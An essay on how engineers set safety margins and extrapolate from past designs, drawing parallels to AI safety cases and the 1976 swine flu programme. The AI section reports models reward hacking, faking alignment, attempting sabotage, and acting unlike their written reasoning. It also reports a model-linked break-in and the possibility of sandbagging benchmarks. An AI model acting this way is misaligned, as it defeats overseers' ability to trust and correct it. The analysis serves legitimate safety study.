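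### What do current codes aim for?

The 1980 factors entered the American load standard in 1982. The standard is now ASCE 7, published by the American Society of Civil Engineers. Its 2022 edition sets these 50-year targets for loads other than earthquakes, tsunamis and extraordinary events such as explosions:

| Type of building | Failure neither sudden nor likely to spread | Failure sudden or likely to spread | Failure sudden and likely to spread |
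|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk to life, such as a barn | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Most buildings | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Large numbers of people at risk, such as a big school | 3.25 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Essential, such as a hospital | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

A reliability index of 3.0 corresponds to about three failures per 100,000 buildings a year. *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22* (Maguire, Bean and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with 10,000 American communities, where snow should cause failures in no more than about one community every three years.

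The Eurocodes, the common European design standards, set 50-year reliability index targets of 3.3, 3.8 and 4.3 for minor, ordinary and severe consequences of failure. The ordinary European target nominally allows about a nineteenth of the failure probability allowed by the American target of 3.0. But the two groups of code writers describe loads and strengths with different statistics, so European buildings are not necessarily 19 times safer.

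European countries also differ from one another because each can adjust some of the factors. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, assessed the choices of 20 countries and found that some produced indices below the target. A second generation of Eurocodes is now replacing the first. BSI, the British standards body, will withdraw the first generation in the UK on 30 March 2028.

Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated how close the new standards come to a reliability index of 3.8. Countries can choose among three ways of combining loads, which gave average indices of 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48. Under the first option, individual designs ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. One reason is that the Eurocodes multiply wind, snow and live loads by the same factor of 1.5, although some of these loads are much more uncertain than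 others. When Köhler and colleagues fitted each factor separately, they got 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for live load, while the factor for permanent load fell from 1.35 to 1.19. The standard deviation of the index fell by almost half.

American code writers made a similar correction for snow in 2022. Since 1980 they had taken the snow load that a site would exceed about once in 50 years and multiplied it by 1.6, a factor averaged from eight locations. This worked poorly in places such as Baltimore, where snow usually melts between storms but a run of unusually cold storms could build up a very heavy load. Minneapolis gets more snow in a typical year, but its worst years differ less from the typical one. Maguire and colleagues report that the new standard sets each site's load directly from the target index. Baltimore's design load for snow on the ground rose to 60 pounds per square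 foot, from 40 under the old method with the 1.6 factor included. The change added about 1% to the total cost of two sample metal buildings there.

### How real are the probabilities?

When targets are fitted to accepted designs, any mistakes in those designs become part of the new code. Ellingwood's team saw this problem in their own results, where the indices for wind and earthquakes were well below those for ordinary weight. They suggested that engineers could show that their wind and earthquake calculations were more cautious than they looked, show that margins for ordinary weight were too high, explain why lower margins were acceptable for wind and earthquakes, or raise those lower margins. The team saw merit in all four options but thought the whole profession should decide. In the meantime, they kept the lower targets because structures did not seem to be having problems.

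Nowak and Kaszyńska defend this reasoning. Code writers rarely have the data to work out the best target directly, so they need a reference point. If engineers have reported no problems with a class of structures, they argue, the existing code is adequate and may even be too cautious. The argument is reasonable for loads that test buildings every year, such as people and furniture. It is much weaker for severe earthquakes, which most buildings have never experienced. A lack of reported problems also can't show whether a code is wasteful, because a brick wall with an index of 7.4 and one with an index of 4 would both almost certainly stay up.

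The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group, instead bases the targets in its *Target Reliability* on how bad a failure would be and how much extra safety costs. For moderate consequences, the one-year target is 4.2 when extra safety has a normal cost and 3.3 when it is expensive. Someone still has to judge what counts as moderate or expensive, but other engineers can see that judgement and dispute it.

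A second objection is that the failure probabilities are only nominal. In one example from the National Bureau of Standards report, the simpler formulas gave the same steel beam an index between 3.97 and 5.26, depending on how the engineer set up the comparison. The failure probabilities implied by those two figures differ by a factor of about 500. The more general method removed this inconsistency and gave 5.14, but the result still depended on the input statistics. For steel girders under the American bridge code, Nowak and Kaszyńska calculated indices of about 4.2, while Nowak and Iatsko, using different traffic data, found values of about 3.5. Extreme loads are also hard to estimate. A snow target of one failure in about 30,000 years depends on weather records that cover well under 150 years.

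Code writers largely accept this objection. The 1980 team called the probabilities "notional" and meant them, at best, for comparing designs, not for predicting how many would fail. Galambos added that real structural failures result from errors and omissions, which the index leaves out. For example, an engineer may misread a drawing, or a builder may leave out a bolt. Galambos expected other controls to catch such mistakes. In terms of the formula that Ord and colleagues proposed for catastrophic risks, the index covers only the case where the safety argument is sound.

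Their reply is convincing when engineers compare two similar steel beams, because errors in the statistics affect both in much the same way, but less so when they compare steel with brick or an old code with a new one. Köhler and colleagues noted that nobody had reported higher failure rates in countries that chose the options with lower indices. But those options had been in use for only about 20 years, and even if the indices were exactly right, they would imply fewer than three extra failures per 10,000 structural parts in 50 years. Failures caused by human error could easily hide a difference that small.

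Code writers can at least check the inputs to the reliability index. The original traffic statistics for American bridges came from a Canadian survey of fewer than 10,000 trucks. Nowak and Iatsko recalculated them using automatic weighing records for 34 million vehicles at 37 locations. They concluded that the load and resistance factors for the most likely combination of load and resistance at failure were 10% to 15% lower than those in the code, but that the design load for short bridges was too light.

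### How much does it cost not to know a building?

Skipping inspection lowered the index for a brick wall from 7.4 to 4.7. The bricks and design were the same, but unchecked workmanship made the wall weaker on average and its strength more variable. Engineers face a larger version of this problem when they assess an old building, because the drawings may be missing and the steel inside a concrete column is hidden.

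Under ASCE 41, the American standard for assessing existing buildings against earthquakes, engineers multiply the calculated strength of each part by a knowledge factor, which is lower when they know less about the building. In the 2017 edition, the factor is 0.75 if there are no design drawings and the engineer has to assume default material strengths. It is normally 0.9 if the engineer takes the strengths from the original drawings without testing, and 1.0 after the usual programme of tests.

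Suppose an engineer calculates that a column can carry 500 kN, and an earthquake would impose 420 kN. With no drawings or tests, the engineer is allowed to count on only 375 kN, so the column fails the check. If drawings are found that confirm the assumed strengths, the allowed figure rises to 450 kN and the column passes. The owner can therefore compare the price of an investigation with the price of strengthening the column. However, tests may also show that the concrete is weaker than the engineer assumed.

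The first-generation European standard, Eurocode 8 Part 3, uses a confidence factor in much the same way. Engineers measure the average strength of the material and divide it by the factor. These are the recommended values, with the amount of investigation that the standard suggests when full original drawings are not available:

| Knowledge of the building | Members whose details the engineer checks | Material samples per floor | Confidence factor | Share of measured strength allowed |
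|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 20% | 1 | 1.35 | 74% |
| Normal | 50% | 2 | 1.20 | 83% |
| Full | 80% | 3 | 1.00 | 100% |

The percentages and samples apply separately to each main type of member, such as beams or columns. If a building's concrete has an average measured strength of 27 megapascals, an engineer with limited knowledge may assume only 20, or 22.5 with normal knowledge.

In some calculations the engineer has to multiply by the confidence factor instead. When a beam bends without breaking, its strength limits the force it can pass to the column beside it, so a beam that is stronger than expected may pass on more force than the column can bear. When engineers check a brittle column, they must assume that the beam is strong and the column is weak, because reducing every strength by the same factor would hide this danger.

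The size of the reductions is plausible. In the steel rod example, nearly doubling the standard deviation raised the required strength from 160 kN to 194 or 229 kN, which is equivalent to counting on 83% or 70% of the original strength. But the factors are round numbers that depend on how much the engineer investigated, regardless of what the investigation found. An engineer who takes three samples per floor uses the same European confidence factor whether the results nearly agree or vary widely.

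Cost also affects the margin for old buildings, but in the opposite direction. Strengthening an existing structure is much more expensive than making a new one stronger, so Nowak and Kaszyńska recommend a target reliability index about 1.0 lower for existing structures. Lowering the index from 3.5 to 2.5 raises the nominal failure probability about 27 times. The knowledge factor is applied separately, so an owner who wants a lower target because of cost still has to accept a reduction for missing evidence.

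### What margin does a new kind of structure need?

A developer who invents a new kind of earthquake-resistant wall has no accepted designs to take a target from. FEMA P-695 (2009), published by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, gives a method for deciding how strong such a new system must be. American codes let designers of some flexible steel frames plan for only an eighth of the earthquake force that would act on the building if it stayed undamaged, because the frames can bend a long way without collapsing. A developer who wants a similar allowance has to show that the new system justifies it.

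The developers first write a full set of design rules and test the components. They use the rules to design a range of sample buildings, then model each one on a computer and run the model through 44 recorded ground motions. They scale the motions up to the intensity at which half of them make the building collapse. They divide that intensity by the intensity of the maximum earthquake considered in the code to get the collapse margin ratio. They then adjust the ratio upwards, because rare, extreme motions tend to do less damage than ordinary records scaled up to the same intensity.

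How large the ratio must be depends on the quality of the evidence. The developers rate the design rules, the test data and the computer models as superior, good, fair or poor, and each rating corresponds to a fixed amount of uncertainty. They combine these with the uncertainty from differences between earthquakes:

s = √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²)

The first term is 0.40 for structures that can deform a long way before they collapse, and the other three come from the ratings. All four are standard deviations of the logarithm of the intensity that causes collapse. The average chance of collapse in the maximum earthquake must be no more than 10% for each group of similar buildings, which requires a margin of e^(1.28s). No single building in the group may exceed 20%, which requires e^(0.84s).

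| Rating | Uncertainty for each rated item | Total if all three have this rating | Average margin required | Minimum for any one building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 0.10 | 0.425 | 1.72 | 1.43 |
| Good | 0.20 | 0.525 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| Fair | 0.35 | 0.725 | 2.53 | 1.84 |
| Poor | 0.50 | 0.950 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The method rounds the totals to the nearest 0.025. Each rating depends on how complete the evidence is and how much confidence it deserves. If both are low, the method gives no rating, and the developers must improve the evidence before continuing.

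Suppose a group of buildings with the new wall has an average adjusted margin of 2.1. If the design rules, test data and models are all good, the required margin is 1.96 and the group passes. If the test data are poor instead, the total uncertainty rises to √(0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.25), or 0.70, and the required margin rises to 2.45, so the group fails. The buildings' calculated chance of collapse in the maximum earthquake rises from about 8% to about 14%, although the simulation results are the same.

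The developers can run more tests. Raising the test data's rating from poor to fair would lower the required margin to 2.16, which is still slightly too high, so they would need a rating of good. Or they can rewrite the design rules to make the walls strong enough to increase the margin by about 17%.

The uncertainty assigned to each rating is itself a judgement, because nobody has seen enough collapses to show that poor test data should get 0.50 rather than 0.40. The formula also assumes that missing evidence makes the calculated margin less certain, but not that it makes the margin too high. If the tests had missed one way the wall can fail, and its true margin were 1.5 instead of 2.1, the chance of collapse would be about 22% even with three good ratings. FEMA P-695 therefore requires an independent panel of engineers to review the design rules, the tests, the models and the ratings.

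## When does past success stop supporting the next design?

Experience, like testing, can miss one of the ways a new design might fail. Engineers often trust a bridge design because earlier bridges of the same type are still standing. But a longer or lighter bridge may face a danger that hardly affected the earlier ones, and then their survival is no evidence that the new bridge will withstand it.

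According to Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle*, Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker examined 143 accidents in *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977) and found a series of bridges that had failed even though engineers considered each type well established.

| Bridge | Year | Type | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, Britain | 1847 | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Girders buckled sideways and twisted |
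| Tay, Britain | 1879 | Truss | Wind, among other factors |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Cantilever | Members in compression buckled |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | Suspension | Wind set the deck moving |
| Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | Steel box girder | Steel plates buckled because of imperfections and stresses left by welding |

Sibly and Walker concluded that the engineers had made the bridges as strong as the accepted method required. The bridges failed because they behaved in a way that the method didn't cover. In each type of bridge, the effect that caused the failure had been secondary in early examples and became decisive as engineers built bigger ones.

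Galileo described the simplest version of this problem in the seventeenth century. He told of ships and obelisks that broke up although their builders had carefully copied the proportions of smaller ones (American Institute of Steel Construction [AISC], 2006). If a builder doubles every dimension of a stone beam, its weight rises eightfold and the stress from that weight doubles. A beam that uses 10% of its strength to hold itself up will use 20% at twice the size, and at ten times the size it will be about to break under its own weight. A builder who knew only that many small beams had stayed up would have no sign of this.

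Designers often struggle to tell in advance which change will matter. The main span at Tacoma Narrows was just over half a mile, well within experience because the George Washington Bridge, completed nine years earlier and still in use, had a longer one. But Brady reports that the Tacoma Narrows span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio for the George Washington Bridge, and that its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000. A light, narrow deck moves more easily in the wind, and the wind destroyed this one four months after the bridge opened.

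Earlier engineers had known about the danger. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, used trusses and extra ties to keep the deck stiff. These worked so well that by the 1900s wind seemed very unlikely to cause a failure, and designers who wanted more slender bridges gradually left the trusses out. There were also newer warnings, as wind was already moving the decks of several suspension bridges, slightly at the Golden Gate and almost destructively at the Thousand Islands Bridge.

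Sibly and Walker chose these bridges because they had failed, so their study can't show how often extending a successful design is a mistake. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the longest span of its day without mishap.

### Do bridges fail every thirty years?

Consecutive failures in the table are between 28 and 33 years apart. If the three middle dates had fallen at random between 1847 and 1970, the chance of four gaps that even would be only about 1 in 4,000. But this calculation does not account for how the dates were selected. Sibly and Walker had 143 accidents to choose from, so they could easily have found some that were evenly spaced. They offered the timing only as "a point for discussion". Their explanation was that thirty years is long enough for one generation of engineers to forget what the previous one knew about the limits of its methods.

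The engineer Henry Petroski used the pattern to predict that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically in or around 2000, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*. Cable-stayed bridges were getting longer and more slender, and some had vibrated unexpectedly, but none failed as he had predicted.

Petroski counted two footbridges instead, as Brady explains. The Passerelle Solférino in Paris swayed under pedestrians in 1999, and the Millennium Bridge in London did so in 2000, but neither collapsed and neither was cable-stayed. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover that the date "might still be in the range", but he later excluded it because the cause was undersized steel plates rather than a new kind of behaviour. With this much freedom to choose what counts, the forecast would be hard to prove wrong. Petroski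 still considers a cable-stayed bridge the most likely to fail, now around 2030.

The footbridges are better evidence for Sibly and Walker's explanation than for the cycle. The sideways push of people's feet had been negligible on shorter, stiffer footbridges but became decisive on these two. American Scientist quotes Sibly describing his doctoral research as mainly about failures caused by "extrapolation" of existing designs. Engineers can watch for such failures even if they don't believe in the cycle.

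### The joint that the building code required

Past success can also mislead engineers if nobody has looked at it closely. By the late 1980s, most American engineers regarded the welded steel moment frame as the best structure for resisting earthquakes. Its strength comes from rigid joints between the beams and columns. In a severe earthquake, the beam ends are supposed to absorb energy by bending permanently, like a paper clip, without breaking. Builders usually welded the top and bottom of each beam to the column and bolted the vertical plate in between.

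The best-known early evidence for this joint came from the University of California, Berkeley, where Egor Popov and R. M. Stephen bent full-size joints back and forth in about 1970. Their beams were 18 and 24 inches deep, and most joints bent a long way before breaking. Designers then specified the joint routinely, and the Uniform Building Code prescribed it for earthquake zones from 1985, according to SAC Joint Venture's *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*.

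Real earthquakes seemed to confirm the tests. After several of them, engineers made cursory inspections, and most of the steel frames appeared undamaged (STRUCTURE magazine, 2019). The engineers found a few fractures in 1971 and 1989 but did not understand their significance or tell the rest of the profession. The 1988 code let engineers use the familiar joint without proving that it would work. To use a different one, they had to prove that it would work and design it to withstand 25% more force.

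By then the familiar joint differed from the one Popov and Stephen had tested. To save money, designers had put rigid joints in fewer places, so each one had to carry more load. They were also using beams up to 36 inches deep. Welders had switched to a faster process that often made the weld metal more brittle. In December 1993, Michael Engelhardt and A. S. Husain published tests of eight large joints, several of which had broken early.

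The Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles the next month, on 17 January 1994. Inspectors eventually found broken joints in more than 100 buildings, from one to 26 storeys tall. *Lessons from damage to steel buildings during the Northridge earthquake* describes damage ranging from cracks that only instruments could detect to completely severed columns. Nobody died and no building collapsed because of these fractures. But many joints had snapped with little or no bending, the kind of failure the design was supposed to prevent. Ceilings and fireproofing hid most of the damage, so if inspections had again been cursory, Northridge might have been counted as another success.

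The engineers interviewed for SAC Joint Venture's *SAC Phase 1 Analytical Studies of Building Performance* named welding practices and materials among the key causes of the damage, and few blamed the size of the ground motion. Brittle welds were already a known problem. AISC recounts that welded ships broke apart during the Second World War in conditions that would not have threatened riveted ones.

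### How closely must a test match the building?

Code officials withdrew the prescribed joint within months, and a large research programme followed. In *Overview of a Program for Reduction of Earthquake Hazards in Steel Frame*, Mahin, Malley and colleagues mention similar unexpected damage from the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California and the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan.

American designers now need test evidence for every type of joint they use in frames that must survive severe shaking. Under the steel code AISC 341, a laboratory bends the joint back and forth by increasing amounts. In the most demanding class of frame, the joint must reach an angle of 0.04 radians while keeping at least 80% of the beam's nominal bending strength. At that angle, a storey four metres high would lean by 16 centimetres. Designers can either use a joint that a committee has already approved, within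 stated limits on size and materials, or supply results from at least two tests of their own.

The code also limits how far designers may extrapolate from their own tests. The test beam must be at least 90% as deep as the beam in the building and at least 75% as heavy per foot. A test on a 24-inch beam weighing 76 pounds per foot can therefore support using beams up to about 27 inches deep and 101 pounds per foot. Under this rule, the Berkeley tests could not have justified a 36-inch beam.

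Designers have to compare each new beam with the one tested in the laboratory, however many slightly smaller beams have survived in real buildings. If they could compare it with the beam in the last successful building and go 5% larger each time, after ten projects their beams would be 63% larger than the one tested.

AISC (2014) reported that engineers had one type of joint before the 1994 Northridge earthquake and none just after it, but would soon have ten. It expected the new joints to perform better in future earthquakes. Laboratory tests make that likely, but the tests are reliable only if they reproduce the features that matter, and before Northridge few engineers thought the welding process was one of them.

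### Building first and measuring along the way

Engineers who dig in soft ground have a harder problem, because they can't test the ground at full size in a laboratory, and the soil may change every few metres. Designing for the worst soil they can imagine would often be very expensive. The American engineer Ralph Peck described an alternative in *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics* (1969).

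Under the observational method, engineers investigate the site well enough to judge both the most probable conditions and the worst ones compatible with the evidence. They design for the most probable conditions. Before work begins, they choose what to measure, such as the movement of a wall, and calculate the values they expect under both sets of conditions. They also decide how to respond to every significant departure from those values that they can foresee. Then they build, measure and change the design if the readings require it.

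Peck used the method for a deep excavation in Chicago. His team designed the struts that held the walls apart to carry smaller loads than the usual cautious rule required. They measured the load in every strut as work went on and kept spare struts ready, but needed only a few of them.

Each planned response needs a trigger that leaves the engineers enough time to act. Suppose a wall becomes dangerous once it has moved 50 millimetres, and fitting an extra strut takes four days. If the wall can move 2 millimetres a day, the trigger can be no higher than 50 − (2 × 4), or 42 millimetres, and if it can move 10 millimetres a day, the limit drops to 10 millimetres. If the engineers expect 20 millimetres of movement even in good soil, a 10-millimetre trigger would require them to strengthen every wall, and the method would save nothing.

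The method is unsafe when a structure can fail without warning, as the Northridge joints did. Peck also ruled it out if the design could not be changed during construction, because measurements are of little use to engineers who can't act on them. He thought the worst mistake was to start work without choosing a response to each foreseeable problem. Someone who has to invent a response after a bad reading may be short of time and under pressure to explain the reading away.

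That pressure contributed to a disaster in Singapore in 2004, when an excavation next to the Nicoll Highway collapsed and killed four people. The walls had moved beyond the agreed limits, but the contractor had recalculated the expected movement, raised the limits and continued digging.

### What do earlier models show about new ones?

AI developers also rely on past success. In its August report, Anthropic argued that its newest models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company didn't know about. Two of the four supporting claims, 3.1 and 3.2, were based on experience with other models.

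For Claim 3.1, Anthropic reasons that it trained its earlier, less capable models in similar ways and would probably have noticed this kind of misalignment in them, but never saw it. For Claim 3.2, it relies on experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave in many situations. The resulting misbehaviour was easy to spot, and Anthropic doubts that ordinary training would produce anything as extreme. It has become less confident of this since an incident at OpenAI that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its February report, Anthropic had said the same kind of evidence showed how difficult it was to produce "coherently or subtly misaligned research models".

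Claim 3.1 depends on the new models' training resembling the old models' training in every way that matters. But developers change their methods with each model, sometimes by accident. The mistakes that thezvi lists from the August report include letting the grading process influence a model's written reasoning and training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Nobody yet knows which of these changes are harmless and which are like the switch to a more brittle weld.

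Claim 3.2 assumes that a model that became misaligned by accident would be as easy to catch as one misaligned on purpose. An Anthropic experiment provides evidence against this. Researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to fake good behaviour and attempt sabotage, which nobody had trained it to do. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in tests that resembled chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. The experiment shows that misbehaviour can spread beyond what the trainers intended and then become harder to see, though it doesn't show that this happens by accident, because the researchers had set up the cheating.

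Both claims also assume that faults are detectable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's training method makes all its models severely misaligned, and its tests have a 90% chance of revealing this. A clean record then lowers the chance of misalignment to about 1% (0.01/0.91). It falls only to about 5% if the tests have a 50% chance of revealing the problem, and stays at 10% if they have no chance. Twenty clean models are no more reassuring than one if the same blind spot would hide the fault in all of them.

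A clean record can also be incomplete. Anthropic found the break-in in August, while preparing records for METR, but it had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. For about seven months, that model's record had looked better than it was. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. That search was far more thorough than the inspections of steel frames before 1994, but a search for signs of internet access would not find a model that had quietly done poor safety research.

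thezvi accepts most of Claim 3.1 but worries that Anthropic gives its past experience too much weight, and finds Claim 3.2 hard for an outsider to evaluate. Some of Anthropic's own staff are reluctant to extrapolate far. evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" and still remained very worried about future ones.

### The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

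The remaining assumption is that nothing important changes suddenly as models become more capable. Anthropic had a chance to test this in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6.

*Over eight months of progress in two* compares Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's graph shows Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. At the earlier rate of about 15.5 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months. Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the change began with Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6.

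Not every test showed such a jump, and scoring a test as pass or fail can make steady progress look sudden. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, but *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had already come very close.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin", but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's assessment, explains that harmful actions had become rarer, but a more capable model could do more damage when it did act harmfully.

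Faults may be harder to detect in a new model than in earlier ones. Anthropic tested whether its models would continue work that undermined safety research. When Mythos Preview did continue, its written reasoning failed to match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. These percentages cover only cases in which a model continued the work, so they don't show that Mythos Preview did so more often. But a monitor who relied on written reasoning, and whose experience came from Opus 4.6, would have badly overestimated how much that reasoning would reveal about Mythos Preview.

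The general conclusion of Claim 3.1 may still have been right for Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that Anthropic concluded the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, partly because its assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model. The record of Opus 4.6 could not have supported that conclusion without the new assessment, because Opus 4.6's capabilities and the match between its reasoning and its actions were both poor guides to its successor.

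Past experience is probably a better guide to the models in the August report. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and found results consistent with progress roughly on trend, but the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic's internal Model 2 was a smaller jump than Mythos Preview, though how big a jump depends on the measure. thezvi notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the capabilities index, or about a month's progress, but scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The second measure is probably more relevant to a claim about sabotaged research, just as the weight of the deck mattered more than the span at Tacoma Narrows.

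### When can one model vouch for another?

A developer can say in advance how far an argument about one model extends to others. Anthropic (2025) did this in its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which set conditions for extending its analysis to a later model with similar capabilities and risks. Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has a similar rule for the whole industry. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code normally requires independent outside evaluators to test the most capable models, but a developer can skip this testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

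The reference model must normally have gone through the Code's full risk assessment and been found to pose acceptable risk. The developer must know enough about how it was built and how it behaves, and have no reasonable grounds to doubt its safety. The new model has to meet three conditions for each type of risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. And there must be no known difference in its design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. If information is missing or measurements are uncertain, the developer has to allow a wide enough safety margin.

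This rule is stricter than the American one for steel joints, which lets designers go slightly beyond the size they have tested. Mythos Preview could not have qualified by comparison with Opus 4.6, because it scored much higher. The rule is mainly useful for smaller or cheaper versions of a model that has already had a full assessment. It should also prevent a developer from moving far from the original evidence in many small steps, since a model that skipped part of the assessment is a poor reference for the next one.

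The condition about known differences is the weakest part. Two models with equal benchmark scores could differ in how faithfully their written reasoning matches their actions, but a developer who hadn't measured this would have no known difference to report. A model that deliberately did badly on the benchmarks could also appear to meet the second condition.

The Code does cover cases where a reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence casts doubt on its safety. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the assessment it skipped. That is a long time in AI, where Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in two months.

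## How do pandemic planners prepare for a disease nobody has seen?

Pandemic planners may not know which earlier disease the next one will resemble, whereas an engineer who builds a longer bridge can measure how much longer it is than the last one. In early 1976, American health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza, which had killed about 500,000 people in the United States, and they persuaded the president to try to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) wrote *The Swine Flu Affair* at the request of the next health secretary, reconstructing the decision from official files and interviews.

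### How "possible" became "will"

The scare began at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, where a sick recruit went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February, the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus in the dead man and three others as swine flu. It belonged to the family of viruses that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and hardly anyone under 50 had any immunity to it. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it, so it was evidently spreading from person to person.

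Many experts were already expecting a pandemic. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had just pointed out in the New York Times that worldwide flu epidemics had come eleven years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. That pattern rested on only two intervals, fewer than the four behind the supposed thirty-year cycle of bridge failures. But investigators checked the rest of New Jersey, other army camps and reports from abroad, and by 10 March had found no person-to-person spread outside Fort Dix.

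CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met that day. Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance between 2% and 20%. Nobody gave a figure at the meeting, because they considered such numbers personal judgement, not science. They agreed only that a pandemic was possible. Over the next two weeks, the claim became stronger as it passed from one official to another.

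| Date in March | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most committee members, in private | A 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic |
| 13 | Memo by David Sencer, head of CDC | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 | A health official, answering David Mathews, the health secretary | Probability "unknown" |
| 15 | Mathews, writing to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
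| 24 | President Gerald Ford, to the public | A "very real possibility" of a dangerous epidemic |

Mathews did ask for the probability. When he heard that it was unknown, he reasoned that it must be greater than zero, and that this was enough to justify acting. He thought no politician could tell voters after a disaster that the government had decided not to try because the chance was only 2% or 5%.

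His note also merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg suspected that some committee members had a single probability in mind for each question. A member who gave both 20% would have put the chance of another 1918 at 4%, and one who gave both 2% would have put it at 0.04%.

Reuel Stallones, a committee member, later explained the decision with a table of four outcomes: a pandemic or no pandemic, each with or without a vaccination programme. Public health suffered avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. On that reasoning, any chance above zero justifies vaccinating everyone, but the table leaves out harm from the vaccine. Suppose a programme would save 20,000 people in a severe pandemic and kill 100 through side effects whether or not one came. On average, it would save more people than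 it killed only if the chance of a severe pandemic were above 100/20,000, or 0.5%. A 4% chance would justify the programme and a chance of one in 2,500 (0.04%) would not, so stating the unspoken probabilities could have settled the question.

Ford did look for dissent. On 24 March he gathered a group of leading scientists, asked for a show of hands in favour of the programme, and then asked for objections. Nobody spoke, and nobody came when he offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone with private doubts. One of the experts later regretted keeping quiet. Meanwhile, people inside the CDC were telling CBS News in confidence that the evidence didn't justify the plan.

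Vaccination began on 1 October. By 16 December, more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Officials suspended the programme that day after finding evidence linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a condition that often causes paralysis and occasionally kills. The pandemic never came, but this is poor evidence against the committee's private estimates, since an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times in ten. Officials can be faulted instead for never giving themselves a way to change their minds.

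### What evidence would have changed the plan?

Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee, thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies. According to a New York Times reporter who was in the room, he asked at what point, in the progress of both the disease and the preparations, planners would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. He got no answer. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg turned this into a question for any large decision made on thin evidence: what evidence, on which things, "would make us change the course we now propose, and to what"?

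The question would have separated two decisions that Sencer's memo presented as a single choice, "go or no go". The decision to make the vaccine was urgent because manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs, which they had to order within about two weeks, but the decision to inject it could have waited for months. Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred Sencer to make the vaccine and name a trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

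Sencer's staff had considered stockpiling the vaccine and rejected it. A vaccine takes two weeks to produce immunity, flu takes a few days to make someone ill, and air travel could carry the virus across the country before clinics were ready. Officials in sceptical states later claimed that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. Whether that was fast enough depends on how quickly the disease spread. After 60 days, 100 cases would become about 38,000 if they doubled every week, and about 3.3 million if they doubled every four days. Like an engineer watching the wall of an excavation, Sencer would have needed a trigger for vaccination early enough to leave time to act, and states that had already planned. The staff's objection therefore supports setting a low trigger more strongly than it supports having none.

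Without a trigger or a numerical probability, the officials had no way to take good news into account. *Reflections* points out that Ford had no grounds for reconsidering in July and August as long as his advisers told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Yet months had passed without another outbreak. Suppose an adviser had put the chance of a pandemic at 10% in March and had thought that a coming pandemic would be 80% likely to appear somewhere by August. By then the adviser's estimate should have fallen to about 2% (0.02/0.92).

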